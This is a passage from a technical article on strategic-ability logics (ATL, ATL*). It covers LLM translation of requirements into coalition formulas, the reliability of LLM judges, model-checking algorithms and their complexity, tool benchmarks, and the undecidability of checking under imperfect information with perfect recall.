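| Right dislocation (a phrase moves to the end) | They can ensure the alarm goes off next, the system and the operator. | ⟨⟨System, Operator⟩⟩X alarm |
| Left dislocation (a phrase moves to the front) | The gate, the machine can ensure it opens next. | ⟨⟨Machine⟩⟩X gate_open |
| Verb phrase ellipsis (repeated words drop out) | Robot 1 can ensure it eventually gets to position 3, and robot 2 can too. | ⟨⟨Robot₁⟩⟩F pos3 ∧ ⟨⟨Robot₂⟩⟩F pos3 |
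| Right node raising (two clauses share an ending) | The cable system can, but the gateway cannot, ensure cables never leak. | ⟨⟨CableSystem⟩⟩G ¬leak ∧ ¬⟨⟨Gateway⟩⟩G ¬leak |
| Quantifier scope | The rover sentence | Both formulas above |

A human reader would hardly notice most of these ambiguities. They test whether the translator attaches each phrase to the right agent. In the second sentence, for example, the gate is not the agent. Only ambiguity in quantifier scope gives two acceptable formulas. The translator must produce both to score, and the user still has to choose between them.

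Aruta and colleagues set aside seven sentences as worked examples and split the other 1,093 into 765 for training, 110 for validation and 218 for testing. They fine-tuned (trained further) four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on the 765 training pairs. These models had 3 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers compared them with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, which they did not fine-tune but gave the seven worked examples in the prompt, a method called few-shot prompting. Semantic accuracy is the share of test sentences for which the output either matched the reference formula exactly or was accepted by a language model acting as judge.

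| Model | Few-shot only | Fine-tuned and few-shot | Best version on the 31 two-reading sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.856 | – | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.843 | – | 0.58 |
| Qwen-Coder-7B | 0.463 | 0.844 | 0.63 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 0.417 | 0.818 | 0.49 |
| Qwen-3B | 0.367 | 0.801 | 0.33 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.349 | 0.766 | 0.27 |

The gap between 0.844 and 0.856 amounts to fewer than three sentences out of 218. Aruta and colleagues estimate the sampling uncertainty on a test set of this size at about ±0.06, so the experiment doesn't establish which system is better. But it shows that a small model can reach this level after training on a few hundred examples, which matters to companies that don't want to send confidential requirements to an outside provider.

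Fine-tuning mostly removed gross errors, such as using CTL quantifiers in place of coalitions. Most of the remaining errors were about who has the ability. All six systems scored between 0.85 and 0.88 on the 187 test sentences with one reading. They did much worse on the 31 sentences with two readings, usually because they gave only one reading or merged the two. With so few sentences, the uncertainty in those scores is about ±0.17.

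### Who decides whether a translation is right

Comparing the output with the reference as text understates quality, because a translator may reasonably write `patient_discharged` where the reference has `discharged`. Without worked examples, GPT-5.4 matched the reference exactly on only 21% of the sentences, but the judge accepted enough of the others to raise the model's accuracy to 69%.

A stricter alternative is logical equivalence. Schön and colleagues count an LTL translation as correct if exactly the same runs satisfy it and the reference formula. This works because both formulas use the same propositions. In the ATL dataset, each translator makes up names from the sentence, and a solver treats `discharged` and `patient_discharged` as unrelated symbols. Aruta and colleagues give this mismatch and the amount of computation ATL* requires as their reasons for not testing equivalence.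 I think the objection about names is limited, because once someone has matched them, a solver could check equivalence for ATL.

They used language models as judges instead, and compared six of them with two human experts on 598 outputs. The sample deliberately over-represented outputs on which the judges disagreed. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, scored highest at 0.59. GPT-4.1 scored 0.44, GPT-5.4 0.24 and GPT-5.2 0.16.

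GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 did badly as judges because they were too strict about names. When both rejected an output that Llama accepted, the experts agreed with Llama 160 times and with the GPT models 26 times. GPT-5.4 was just as strict with its own few-shot translations, scoring them 0.634, while Llama scored them 0.856.

Aruta and colleagues conclude that judges get less reliable as generators get stronger, but their evidence for this general claim is thin. Only GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 served as both generator and judge, and Gemma-2-27B, a smaller open-weight model, judged about as badly as GPT-5.4 (0.25). The data do support the conclusions that a good translator may be a poor judge and that the choice of judge matters a lot. When accuracy is averaged over all six judges, it drops from 0.844 to 0.731 for the best fine-tuned model and from 0.856 to 0.681 for GPT-5.4.

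The judges had instructions to reject logically equivalent rewrites, such as ¬F ¬p for G p, so some of the formulas recorded as errors may be correct.

The experts accepted at least one formula that they should have rejected. The sentence required, among other things, that a request remain pending until someone supplied a missing detail, which is written pending U supplied. The model reversed the operands and wrote supplied U pending. Under the semantics of "until", that formula is already true if the request is pending now, and it requires nothing further. All six judges correctly rejected the output, but the two experts, after discussion, called it faithful.

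Even the worked examples are open to dispute. One, adapted from Sun Tzu, contains the claim "we can prevent the enemy from engaging us" and has this formula:

⟨⟨We⟩⟩(¬wish_to_fight → F(throw_something_odd_in_his_way ∧ G ¬enemy_engages_us))

The formula allows the enemy to engage first, provided that it stops for good by the time we throw something odd in its way.

### A wrong formula can pass

Aruta and colleagues connected their translator to VITAMIN, a prototype model checker for multi-agent systems. The user types a requirement, the translator returns a formula, and VITAMIN parses it as it would a handwritten one. If the formula is malformed, VITAMIN uses its built-in generator instead. VITAMIN has a separate parser for each logic, 12 in all according to *A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (2025).

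A parser catches unbalanced brackets, malformed coalitions and operators that don't belong to the logic, but not a wrong coalition, a reversed "until" or a missing condition, because these errors still produce well-formed formulas. Schön and colleagues' translator builds LTL formulas from answers to multiple-choice questions, so its output always parses, but they warn that a well-formed formula may not mean what the user intended.

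An accuracy of about 85% means that roughly one formula in seven is wrong. The railway gate in the previous section had five requirements. If errors are independent, the chance of translating all five correctly is 0.85⁵, or about 44%. The best systems reached 88% on sentences with one reading, which would raise that chance to 53%. The experts wrote the sentences for the benchmark, so real requirements may be easier or harder to translate.

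Model checking will expose some of these errors, but mainly the less dangerous ones. If a mistranslated formula is too strong, the system will often fail the check, and someone will investigate and may find the mistake. If it is too weak, the system passes and nobody has a reason to look. For example, the translation prompt warns against confusing these two formulas:

⟨⟨Machine⟩⟩G(paid → ticket_printed)

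⟨⟨Machine⟩⟩(G paid → ticket_printed)

The second requires a ticket only if paid is true at every moment of the run. If nobody has paid at the start, a machine that never prints anything satisfies it.

Omissions have the same effect. One requirement in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) was that only the user who started a call could talk, while the others could only listen. The generated formulas often covered the talking user or the listening users, but not both.

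Program verification has the same problem. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The paper's benchmark includes 182 cases in the verification language Dafny in which the program passes verification even though the specification and its English description disagree. The cases were chosen to have this property, so the number doesn't measure how often it happens in practice.

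### Checks on the formula itself

The most obvious check is **back-translation**, which means translating the formula back into English and comparing the result with the original requirement. In claimcheck, one model describes the formal statement without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares that description with the requirement. Amster and colleagues tested this on 3,234 pairs in four formal languages. They averaged the share of faithful statements accepted and the share of faulty ones rejected, and claimcheck scored 4.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than a single model that saw both sides and had the same guidance. But most of the gain came from accepting more of the faithful statements. In Lean, claimcheck caught 88.4% of the faulty statements, compared with 95.9% for the single model, which is a bad trade if the statement is a safety requirement.

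*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used back-translation to decide whether to accept a temporal formula or withhold it. When GPT-5.2 translated into signal temporal logic, a logic for quantities that vary over time, a wrong translation looked more suspicious than a right one in only 63% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Also checking whether repeated translations agreed raised this to 71%, but 37.5% of the translations that agreed were still wrong.

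Back-translation can also reproduce the original ambiguity. The collective rover formula might be translated as "the rovers can guarantee that they will never enter a hazardous area", which a reader could easily mistake for the distributive claim. A useful back-translation would have to state whether the rovers act together or each succeeds whatever the others do. None of these studies tested coalition formulas, though the method does not exclude them.

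**Vacuity tests.** A formula holds vacuously if it is true for an uninteresting reason, as when "every request gets a response" holds because no requests ever arrive. Tests for this exist for CTL and the more expressive CTL*. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) shows that detecting vacuity is in general as hard as deciding whether a formula has a model, but no harder than model checking for some practically important fragments. There seems to be no published vacuity test for ATL or other coalition logics.

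A coalition may also be able to satisfy a formula vacuously by preventing its triggering condition. A ticket machine that can refuse all payments satisfies ⟨⟨Machine⟩⟩G(paid → ticket_printed) without ever printing a ticket. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes a related check for two-player games, which finds the positions from which a system can make its own assumptions about the environment false. In ATL, the specifier can also check ⟨⟨Machine⟩⟩G ¬paid. If that is true, the original formula must also be true, and the specifier should probably write a stronger requirement.

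**Examples.** To help a user check an LTL formula, one can show them runs that satisfy it and runs that don't. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) supplies such runs with its sentences. For a coalition formula, each example has to be a whole game, because games with the same possible runs can give a coalition different powers, as the two switch games in the first section showed. *Learning Branching-Time Properties in CTL and ATL via Constraint Solving* (2024) uses whole games, but to find a formula that fits them, not to check a translator's output.

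The available check for ATL is satisfiability, meaning whether any game makes the formula true. *MsATL* (2020) presents a tool that performs this check and looks for a minimal example game for the specifier to inspect. Walther, Lutz and colleagues proved in *ATL Satisfiability is Indeed ExpTime-Complete* (2006) that the worst-case time is exponential in the formula's length, but requirements are usually short.

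A minimal game for a single formula may not show how the two rover formulas differ, since a world without hazardous areas satisfies both. Asking for a game in which the collective formula is true and the distributive one is false would be more useful. One possible answer is a game in which one rover can push another into a crater. The person who wrote the requirement can then decide whether such a system should pass.

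## Checking a guarantee when every agent sees everything

The model-checking algorithm for ATL is short enough to work through by hand on the running example. We assume for now that every agent always knows the current state.

### Working backwards from the goal

The algorithm rests on a single operation, which Alur and colleagues write as Pre(A, S). It gives the set of states in which the members of coalition A have moves that put the next state in the set S, whatever moves the outsiders make. In the running example, Pre({w}, {wait}) is {clean, bad}, because the writer can hold in either state and return play to wait. Pre({w}, {done}) contains only done, because in clean the writer's approval isn't enough. Pre({w, r}, {done}) is {clean, done}.

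To check ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ, start with the states where φ is true and keep adding the states from which A can force play into the set built so far:

Z₀ = the states where φ is true

Zᵢ₊₁ = Zᵢ ∪ Pre(A, Zᵢ)

After i rounds, the set contains the states from which A can guarantee φ within i steps. The set never shrinks and the model is finite, so eventually a round adds no states and the algorithm stops.

To check ⟨⟨w, r⟩⟩F done, the algorithm starts with {done}. The first round adds clean, because w and r can both approve there. The second round adds nothing, because x can submit a poisoned request from wait, and play goes from bad to wait or breach. The result is {done, clean}, so the formula is false in wait. If x joins the coalition, the algorithm adds every state except breach. It adds wait after clean, because x can submit a clean request, and then bad, because w or r can hold and return play to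 wait.

For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ, the algorithm instead starts with all the states where φ is true and repeatedly removes those from which A can't force the next state to be in the current set, so Zᵢ₊₁ = Zᵢ ∩ Pre(A, Zᵢ).

| Formula | Start | What the rounds do | Result | In wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨w, r⟩⟩F done | done | add clean | done, clean | false |
| ⟨⟨w, r, x⟩⟩F done | done | add clean, then wait, then bad | all but breach | true |
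| ⟨⟨w⟩⟩G ¬breach | all but breach | remove nothing | all but breach | true |
| ⟨⟨x⟩⟩G ¬breach | all but breach | remove bad | wait, clean, done | true |
| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬breach | all but breach | remove bad, then wait, then clean | done | false |

The writer's set of four harmless states is stable from the first step, because the writer can hold in *bad*. Agent x has no move in *bad*, so that state drops out of x's set, but x can still avoid reaching it by submitting only clean requests. With no agents in the coalition, states continue to drop out, working backwards from *bad*, until only *done* is left.

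Each result is a fixed point, a set that another round leaves unchanged. A rule can have several fixed points, so it matters where the algorithm starts. Applying the growing rule for ⟨⟨w, r⟩⟩F done to all five states changes nothing, even though w and r can't guarantee done from wait. Play stays within the five states, but nothing forces it to reach done. Starting from {done} gives the least fixed point, which contains only states from which w and r can guarantee reaching done. For G, the coalition only has to keep play inside the set forever, so the algorithm computes the greatest fixed point.

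To check the "until" formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ), the algorithm follows the rule for F, starting from the states where ψ is true, but adds only states where φ is true.

The algorithm evaluates nested formulas from the inside out. An example is ⟨⟨w⟩⟩G(¬done ∧ ⟨⟨w, r, x⟩⟩F done), the formula about a writer who blocks every request although all three agents could still complete one. The inner part, ⟨⟨w, r, x⟩⟩F done, is true in every state except breach, and the algorithm then treats it as an ordinary proposition. It and ¬done are both true only in wait, clean and bad. The writer can keep play within those three states by holding, so the whole formula is true in wait. The algorithm computes the inner set without regard to the writer's outer plan, which is why agents in ATL can abandon their strategies.

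### The strategy comes with the answer

Bulling, Dix and Jamroga describe the algorithm in *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability* as computing a winning strategy step by step. When a state is added to the growing set for F, the coalition has a combination of moves in that state that forces play into states already in the set, and recording that combination is enough. Following the recorded moves then brings play closer to the goal at every step. For all three agents and F done, the recorded strategy is to submit a clean request in wait, approve in clean, and hold in bad.

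Staying inside the final set is not enough. If agent x submitted a poisoned request every time and the writer held every time, play would stay in the set forever without reaching done.

For G, any move that is sure to keep play inside the set works. The writer must hold in bad but can make any move in clean, so "always hold" and "hold only in bad" both qualify. An engineer could therefore use the result as a filter that stops the writer from approving in bad and blocks nothing else, without choosing a particular plan.

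The recorded moves depend only on the current state, so memoryless strategies are enough for ATL when the agents see everything, as Bulling and colleagues point out.

If the coalition lacks a guarantee, the outsiders have a reply to every combination of moves it can make. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby call this way of replying a co-strategy in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*. In wait, x replies by submitting a poisoned request, which x could really do. In rock-paper-scissors, the reply is whatever beats the first player's choice, and nobody can play that without seeing the choice first. A failed check may therefore reveal an attack that works in theory but that no outsider could carry out.

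### Where the linear bound comes from, and what it hides

Checking ATL takes time proportional to the number of transitions, m, times the length of the formula. The formula's length matters because the algorithm handles each part of the formula once. Keeping the time proportional to m takes some care, since recomputing Pre from scratch in every round could mean going through all the transitions as many times as there are states. Alur and colleagues avoid this by splitting each step in two, so that the coalition picks its moves and then the outsiders reply. For {w, r} in the running example, this adds 11 intermediate positions, one for each joint move. Known algorithms solve the resulting turn-based game in time proportional to its size.

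But m can be enormous compared with what an engineer writes down. Bulling and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number N is prime by trial division, which takes about √N divisions. That is polynomial in N but exponential in the number of digits in N. A 12-digit number can need a million divisions, and every two extra digits multiply the work by ten.

One source of growth is the number of agents, because each combination of their moves is a separate transition. If a committee of 20 agents decided on poisoned requests in the running example, the rule "breach if all 20 approve, otherwise wait" would fit on one line but stand for over a million transitions.

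Working directly from the one-line rule makes Pre harder to compute. Laroussinie and colleagues analyse models of this type, which list the states but give the next state by conditions on the agents' moves. Suppose each agent controls one yes-or-no variable, and the next state is good if some Boolean formula is true. Computing Pre then means deciding whether the coalition can choose values for its variables that make the formula true for every choice of the outsiders' values. The matching game, in which player 1 wants both moves to agree, is the smallest example. No known method solves this problem in polynomial time as the number of variables grows.

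In an earlier paper, Jamroga and Dix somewhat underestimated the complexity of checking ATL on such models. Laroussinie and colleagues traced the mistake to negation, since the proposed algorithm mishandled games where neither side has a guarantee. Specialists can also wrongly infer "the outsiders can enforce ¬φ" from "A can't enforce φ".

The number of states is the other source of growth. If ten agents have ten local states each, describing them takes a hundred lines, but they can be in ten billion joint states.

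| How the engineer writes the model | Worst-case cost of checking ATL |
|---|---|
| Every transition in a table | Polynomial |
| A list of states, with conditions on moves for the next state | Between NP and PSPACE (complete for a class called Δ₃ᴾ) |
| A separate description of each agent's local states | Exponential |

The first two rows come from Laroussinie and colleagues, and the last from Bulling and colleagues. All the rows concern the same problem and differ only in the measure used. I'd treat the last row as the relevant one for software.

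### Goals that depend on the past

ATL* needs a different method, because a set of states no longer carries enough information. Take the requirement that w and r prevent breach and, if a clean request arrives, complete one:

⟨⟨w, r⟩⟩(G ¬breach ∧ (F clean → F done))

Whether w and r can win from the state wait depends on what has already happened. If no clean request has arrived, they can win. Either x submits poisoned requests forever, and they don't have to complete any, or x submits a clean one and they approve it. But if they have already turned down a clean request, they must still complete one, and they lose because x can make sure they never get another chance.

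The remedy is to pair the game with an automaton, a simple machine that follows the run and records what the formula still requires. Here it needs four states: nothing owed, completion owed, completed, and breached. Pairing these with the game's five states gives 20 combinations, of which seven can arise when play starts in wait. The algorithm then solves a parity game on these pairs. Each position in a parity game has a number, and the coalition wins an infinite run if the smallest number that keeps recurring is even. We can give 1 to "completion owed" and "breached" and 0 to the other two, so that the coalition loses a run that stays in "completion owed" forever.

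Most of the computation comes from the automaton, which can need a number of states doubly exponential in the formula's length ℓ. Alur and colleagues show that no method can avoid doubly exponential time in the worst case, because checking ATL* includes the problem of deciding whether any program can meet an LTL specification against every possible input, which already takes that long.

If the formula is fixed, the checking time is polynomial in the size of the model. But Schewe notes in _ATL* Satisfiability is 2EXPTIME-Complete_ that in the known algorithms, the degree of that polynomial is exponential in the length of the formula.

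Allowing only memoryless strategies lowers the complexity to PSPACE. One can then guess a strategy, delete the transitions it rules out and check an ordinary LTL formula on what remains, as Bulling and colleagues explain. But this checks a different guarantee, because a coalition that needs to turn left on its first visit to a state and right on its second will fail.

Full Strategy Logic is even harder to check. Each switch between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy" can add another exponential to the running time, and a formula may contain any number of switches, so the running time is non-elementary. The easier fragment described earlier, known as the one-goal fragment, takes doubly exponential time, as ATL* does.

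### What the tools can handle

To avoid listing every state, practical tools store a set of states as a Boolean formula over the system's variables, in a compressed form called a binary decision diagram (BDD). A set with millions of members can have a small diagram if a simple rule describes it, although some sets have no small diagram. The tool then computes Pre by operating on the diagrams. When agents take turns, for instance, a state is in Pre(A, S) if it is A's turn and some next state is in S, or if it is someone else's turn and every next state is in S. Model checkers for CTL already worked this way, so Alur and colleagues only had to replace the step that computes predecessors.

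MOCHA, from the late 1990s, was the first well-known tool for checking guarantees written in ATL. It reads models written in the Reactive Modules language. MCMAS followed in the 2000s and became the usual reference point for research on multi-agent systems. Its input language describes each agent separately, and later extensions handle Strategy Logic and its one-goal fragment.

In 2025 Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli presented what they describe as the first tool for all of ATL*. It uses the automaton method described above and represents both the game and the automaton with BDDs. For runs that end, a simpler automaton is enough, and the coalition only has to avoid finishing with the goal unmet.

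They tested the tool on an ordinary desktop processor with 16 GB of memory. In one benchmark, a coalition has to raise a counter to its maximum within a limited number of steps. A version that lists states explicitly took over 27 hours on a model with nearly 500,000 states, while the BDD version handled more than 3 million states in under an hour and a half. This is a large improvement in handling big models, but the benchmark doesn't test hard formulas, because its property is a single "eventually", which plain ATL can express.

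The tool reached its limits much sooner with longer formulas. On a model with only about 1,000 states, the researchers checked that a coalition could make the counter pass through a series of values, and kept lengthening the series. The running time grew slowly up to 11 values and exponentially from 12. From 19 values on, the tool gave no answer because all three programs it uses to build automata ran out of resources. The tool runs these programs in parallel and takes the first result. Without this, the limit would have come at 17 values.

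Those tests concern finite runs. On infinite runs, the tool was slower than the MCMAS extension for one-goal Strategy Logic, often by several orders of magnitude. The researchers compared the two on a scheduler that shares a resource among several processes, checking whether each process has a strategy to ensure that it never waits forever.

| Processes | States | One-goal MCMAS | ATL*AS |
|---|---|---|---|
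| 2 | 9 | 0.2 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 3 | 21 | 4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 4 | 49 | 3.9 minutes | 3.2 seconds |
| 5 | 113 | 72 minutes | 6.9 seconds |
| 6 | 257 | 16.9 hours | 21 seconds |

With six processes, the older tool needed almost 17 hours and the new one 21 seconds, a factor of about 2,800. The older tool is slower partly because it supports a more general logic. I find the number of states more sobering than the ratio, because a model with 257 states is tiny.

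The same article includes a more realistic example, in which one attacker moves among five servers and two automated defenders share a budget. Each defensive action uses part of that budget. The tool checked models with over a million states in under an hour when runs had a fixed length. The researchers also searched for the smallest budget that lets the defenders guarantee that no server remains compromised after ten steps. This budget depended on how the defenders turn warning signs into suspicion. It was 10 units if they weigh the signs proportionally, 12 if they react aggressively to critical ones, and 14 under either of two other rules.

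An engineer could use such a number directly, but it depends on the assumption that every agent sees everything. Real defenders can't see what the attacker is doing, and the researchers approximate this by limiting a defender's actions according to the level of suspicion. Within those limits, a strategy can still depend on the full state of the system, including facts no defender has observed, so the true minimum could be higher.

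### Whether any system could meet the specification

Model checking needs a model, and early in a project there may not be one. A designer can instead ask whether the specification is satisfiable, that is, whether any game at all makes it true. Suppose the specification requires that the writer can publish a document in the next step and that the reviewer can stop publication in the next step:

⟨⟨w⟩⟩X published ∧ ⟨⟨r⟩⟩X ¬published

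Each requirement is reasonable on its own, but the two contradict each other. If the writer could guarantee that the document is published and the reviewer could guarantee that it is not, then by superadditivity they could jointly make it both published and not published. No design can satisfy both requirements, so it is better to discover the contradiction before building anything.

For ATL, satisfiability takes exponential time to decide, whereas checking a model with all its transitions listed takes only polynomial time. Schewe proved that for ATL* both problems are in the same complexity class, doubly exponential time. If the specification is satisfiable, his procedure also constructs a game that meets it, which could serve as the starting point for a design.

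Satisfiability can also establish that something is impossible, which checking one model after another never could. Alice and Bob want to sign a contract over a network, and neither wants to be bound while the other is still free to walk away. A protocol is fair if Bob cannot obtain Alice's signature unless Alice can obtain his as well. One way to write this half of the requirement is

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(bob_has_signature → ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩F alice_has_signature)

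where each proposition means that the person named holds the other's signature. Schewe reports that satisfiability checking can automate the proof that fair contract signing is impossible without a trusted third party, given other standard requirements. The proof covers every protocol that meets those requirements, including protocols nobody has thought of.

The other requirements matter because fairness alone is easy to satisfy, for example by a protocol in which nobody ever signs. Fairness also holds in a game where the two signatures change hands in a single step if both parties choose to sign, much as a request in the running example takes effect only if both controllers approve it. On a real network, this step would require a trusted third party to hold the first signature until the second arrived. The specification has to exclude such a step, or the satisfiability checker will return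 it as a solution.

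## When agents see only part of the situation

The plan "approve in clean, hold in bad" assumes that the writer can tell a poisoned request from a clean one. Real attackers try to make the two look alike. When the model includes this similarity, only some of the guarantees still hold, and checking them becomes much harder.

### Uniform strategies

To model a limited view, the modeller specifies which states are indistinguishable to each agent, meaning that they look the same to it. The agent must have the same moves available in all of them, since otherwise it could use its available moves to tell them apart. A **uniform strategy** assigns the same move to indistinguishable states. If the agent has perfect recall, a uniform strategy assigns the same move to any two histories that have the same length and look the same to the agent at every step.

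Suppose that the writer and the reviewer notice when a request arrives but cannot tell clean from bad. We can call such an agent blind. Consider this goal:

⟨⟨w, r⟩⟩(G ¬breach ∧ (GF clean → F done))

The two agents must prevent breach and, if clean requests keep arriving forever, complete at least one. This requirement is weaker than the earlier one, under which they had to complete one even if only a single clean request arrived. If both agents can see whether the state is clean or bad, they can meet the weaker requirement by approving in clean and holding in bad.

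If both agents are blind, they cannot guarantee the goal, even with perfect recall. Under any pair of uniform strategies, if x submits only clean requests, either there is a first request that both agents approve or there isn't. If there is, the run in which x poisons that request looks the same to them up to that point, so they approve it and play enters breach. If there isn't, x can submit clean requests forever and none goes through. The outside agent does not need to know their plan, because the formula covers every run, including those in which x poisons the right request by luck.

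The goal succeeds when only the writer can tell clean requests from poisoned ones, because one agent that can do so is enough if the other does not block it. The reviewer always approves, while the writer approves clean requests and holds poisoned ones, so the first clean request goes through and no poisoned one does.

A specification that mentions only safety would not reveal any of this, because ⟨⟨w⟩⟩G ¬breach remains true for a blind writer, who can always hold. But a blind writer can no longer guarantee safety and usefulness together.

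Researchers disagree about whether an agent can sensibly have a goal that it cannot observe. Alur and colleagues allow a coalition formula only if every member can observe all the propositions in its task, which rules out the goal above when the reviewer is blind. Bulling and colleagues use a version without this restriction. The example supports the more permissive version, because the reviewer contributes to the goal just by approving everything.

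The robots with the carriage lose abilities in the same way. With full sight, the first robot could keep the carriage out of position 1 by waiting at position 0 and pushing at position 2. Bulling and colleagues let this robot see only the colour of the floor, which is the same at those two positions. The plan is then no longer uniform, and no other uniform plan keeps the carriage out of position 1.

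### A strategy that works and a strategy known to work

Suppose again that both controllers are blind and a clean request has just arrived. Is ⟨⟨w, r⟩⟩X done true? "Always approve" is a uniform strategy, and from this state it leads to done. But the controllers can't tell whether the request is poisoned, and if it is, the same strategy leads to breach.

He and colleagues distinguish two readings of the formula. The objective reading requires the coalition's strategy to succeed from the current state. The subjective reading requires the same strategy to succeed from every state that some member considers possible. In the example, the formula is true objectively and false subjectively.

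There is also an intermediate case. Jamroga imagines robots rescuing people from a burning building and separates three claims: the robots can rescue everyone, they know that they can, and they know how to do it. Let the controllers' goal be to handle the present request correctly:

(clean → X done) ∧ (bad → X wait)

Two controllers that can't see whether a request is clean or poisoned still know that some strategy achieves the goal, because "always approve" works if the request is clean and "always hold" works if it is poisoned. But they don't know which one to follow. To know that they can achieve the goal, they need a working strategy for each state they consider possible, and the strategy may differ from state to state. They know how to achieve it only if a single strategy works in all of those states.

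With several agents, it also matters who has the knowledge. Suppose a clean request arrives, and the writer can see but the reviewer is blind. The writer knows that if it filters and the reviewer approves, the request will be completed in the next step. The reviewer doesn't know this, so the subjective reading of ⟨⟨w, r⟩⟩X done is false. It would be true if the two could pool their knowledge into what logicians call distributed knowledge. Common knowledge is the most demanding notion. It requires that everyone knows, that everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

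Even complete sight does not guarantee coordination. Suppose that both controllers can tell the requests apart, and consider two plans:

- The writer filters and the reviewer approves everything.
- The reviewer filters and the writer approves everything.

Both plans achieve the goal, and both agents know this. But if each agent expects the other to filter, both approve everything and the first poisoned request causes a breach. To rely on a joint strategy, the agents need to know which one they are following, and each needs to know that the other knows.

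The objective reading is enough if a developer writes both strategies and play starts in a state that everyone recognises, such as wait, because the developer has already done the coordinating. Agents that work out their own plans while running need the shared knowledge.

That knowledge can also help an agent learn more about the situation. Sierra Miranda's *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) contrasts uninformed semantics, in which agents know nothing in advance about one another's strategies, with informed semantics, in which the strategies are common knowledge. In the informed case, agents can draw conclusions from the moves they observe. If the blind reviewer knows that the writer holds only in bad, and sees the writer's vote afterwards, the reviewer can infer from a hold that the request was poisoned. Most earlier work adopts one of the two semantics. Sierra Miranda's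 model lets the specifier state who knows whose strategy, and model checking is decidable for formulas without common-knowledge operators.

### Memoryless agents

Memory makes no difference to ATL formulas when agents see everything, but it does when they have only a partial view. Take ⟨⟨w, r, x⟩⟩F done in the state bad, where a poisoned request is waiting. If the controllers can see, they hold, x submits a clean request, and they approve it. Blind memoryless controllers cannot do this because they must act the same way on every request. To approve the clean request, they would both have to approve the poisoned one too. Blind controllers with perfect recall can succeed by holding on the first request and approving the second.

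The backward algorithm from the previous section gets the memoryless case wrong. It adds clean to the winning set because both controllers can approve there, and later adds bad because one of them can hold there. But a blind controller cannot approve in clean and hold in bad, because it must make the same move in all states that look the same to it. The algorithm therefore cannot build a strategy one state at a time. Uniformity is a condition on how moves in different runs relate to each other. Computer scientists call such conditions hyperproperties, and *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (2025) formally connects them to strategy logic with imperfect information.

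The guess-and-check method from the previous section still works, provided that each guess is a whole uniform strategy. Checking a guess is fast, but there may be exponentially many strategies to guess from. According to *I Would If I Could* (2026), the number of guesses the method needs grows only linearly. Bulling and colleagues give the exact complexity class as Δ₂ᴾ, the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve given instant answers to questions in NP. For ATL* with memoryless strategies, the class remains PSPACE, as it is when agents see the whole situation.

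Checking what a coalition can guarantee under a partial view can be hard even for a single step. Bulling and colleagues originally stated that checking formulas of Coalition Logic takes polynomial time in this setting, but an erratum to their chapter withdraws the claim. The problem is polynomial for coalitions of up to two agents and NP-hard for larger ones. Their algorithm looked for one joint move that works in every state some member considers possible, so it missed strategies in which a member who can tell those states apart moves differently in them, as the writer does when it filters for a blind reviewer.

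When measured against the short descriptions that engineers write, the complexity of the memoryless problem rises to a class called P^NEXP, as He and colleagues prove. This class is defined like Δ₂ᴾ, but with instant answers to questions in NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. An earlier published result had wrongly placed the problem in NEXP itself. One-step formulas are already this hard on the subjective reading, but they are in PSPACE on the objective reading. Checking whether agents know what to do can therefore be harder than checking whether they can do it.

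### Why perfect recall makes the problem undecidable

| What the coalition's members see and remember | Checking ATL on a fully listed model |
|---|---|
| Everything | Polynomial |
| A partial view, no memory | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| A partial view, perfect recall, one member | Exponential (shown for games in which agents take turns) |
| A partial view, perfect recall, several members | Undecidable |

For a coalition with one member, Alur and colleagues rewrite the game from that agent's point of view. The rewritten game can be exponentially larger, but the agent sees everything in it, so the ordinary algorithm applies. Every method takes exponential time in the worst case, even if the formula is fixed.

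This approach fails with two members, because there is no single point of view to adopt. The writer's best action depends on what the reviewer will do, which depends on what the reviewer has seen, and the writer may not know that. Alur and colleagues stated that the problem is undecidable, based on a personal communication from the computer scientist Mihalis Yannakakis. Other researchers repeated the result for years without a published proof, and Bulling and colleagues listed it as a conjecture. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) proved it in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*.

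Any Turing machine can be turned into a game with three agents. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer with an unlimited tape, divided into cells, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. In the game, agents 1 and 2 each observe a single yes-or-no proposition, and agent 3 observes everything. The formula ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G ok is true in this game exactly if the machine never halts. No algorithm can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever halt, so no algorithm can check ATL in this setting.

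Each run of the game represents one cell of the tape, or a separator between two cells, and agent 3's choices determine which. Agents 1 and 2 can't fully tell which run they are in. Suppose that the machine's next step moves the head to the right:

1. In the run for the cell under the head, agent 1 can avoid an error state only by making the move that corresponds to the machine's next step.
2. The run for the separator on the right looks the same to agent 1, so it must make the same move there. The separator's state now records the step.
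3. In the separator's run, agent 2 can avoid the error state only by repeating that move. The run for the next cell looks the same to agent 2, so it repeats the move there too, and the head arrives at the next cell.

For a step to the left, the agents swap roles. They can keep ok true forever only by simulating the machine correctly, step by step, which they can do forever only if the machine never halts.

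With one agent, the runs that look alike to it form separate groups. With two agents, the first run can look like the second to agent 1, the second like the third to agent 2, and so on without end. Information can pass along this chain over any distance, although the agents never communicate. The formula is already very simple, and three agents are enough, so limiting the specification language would not help much.

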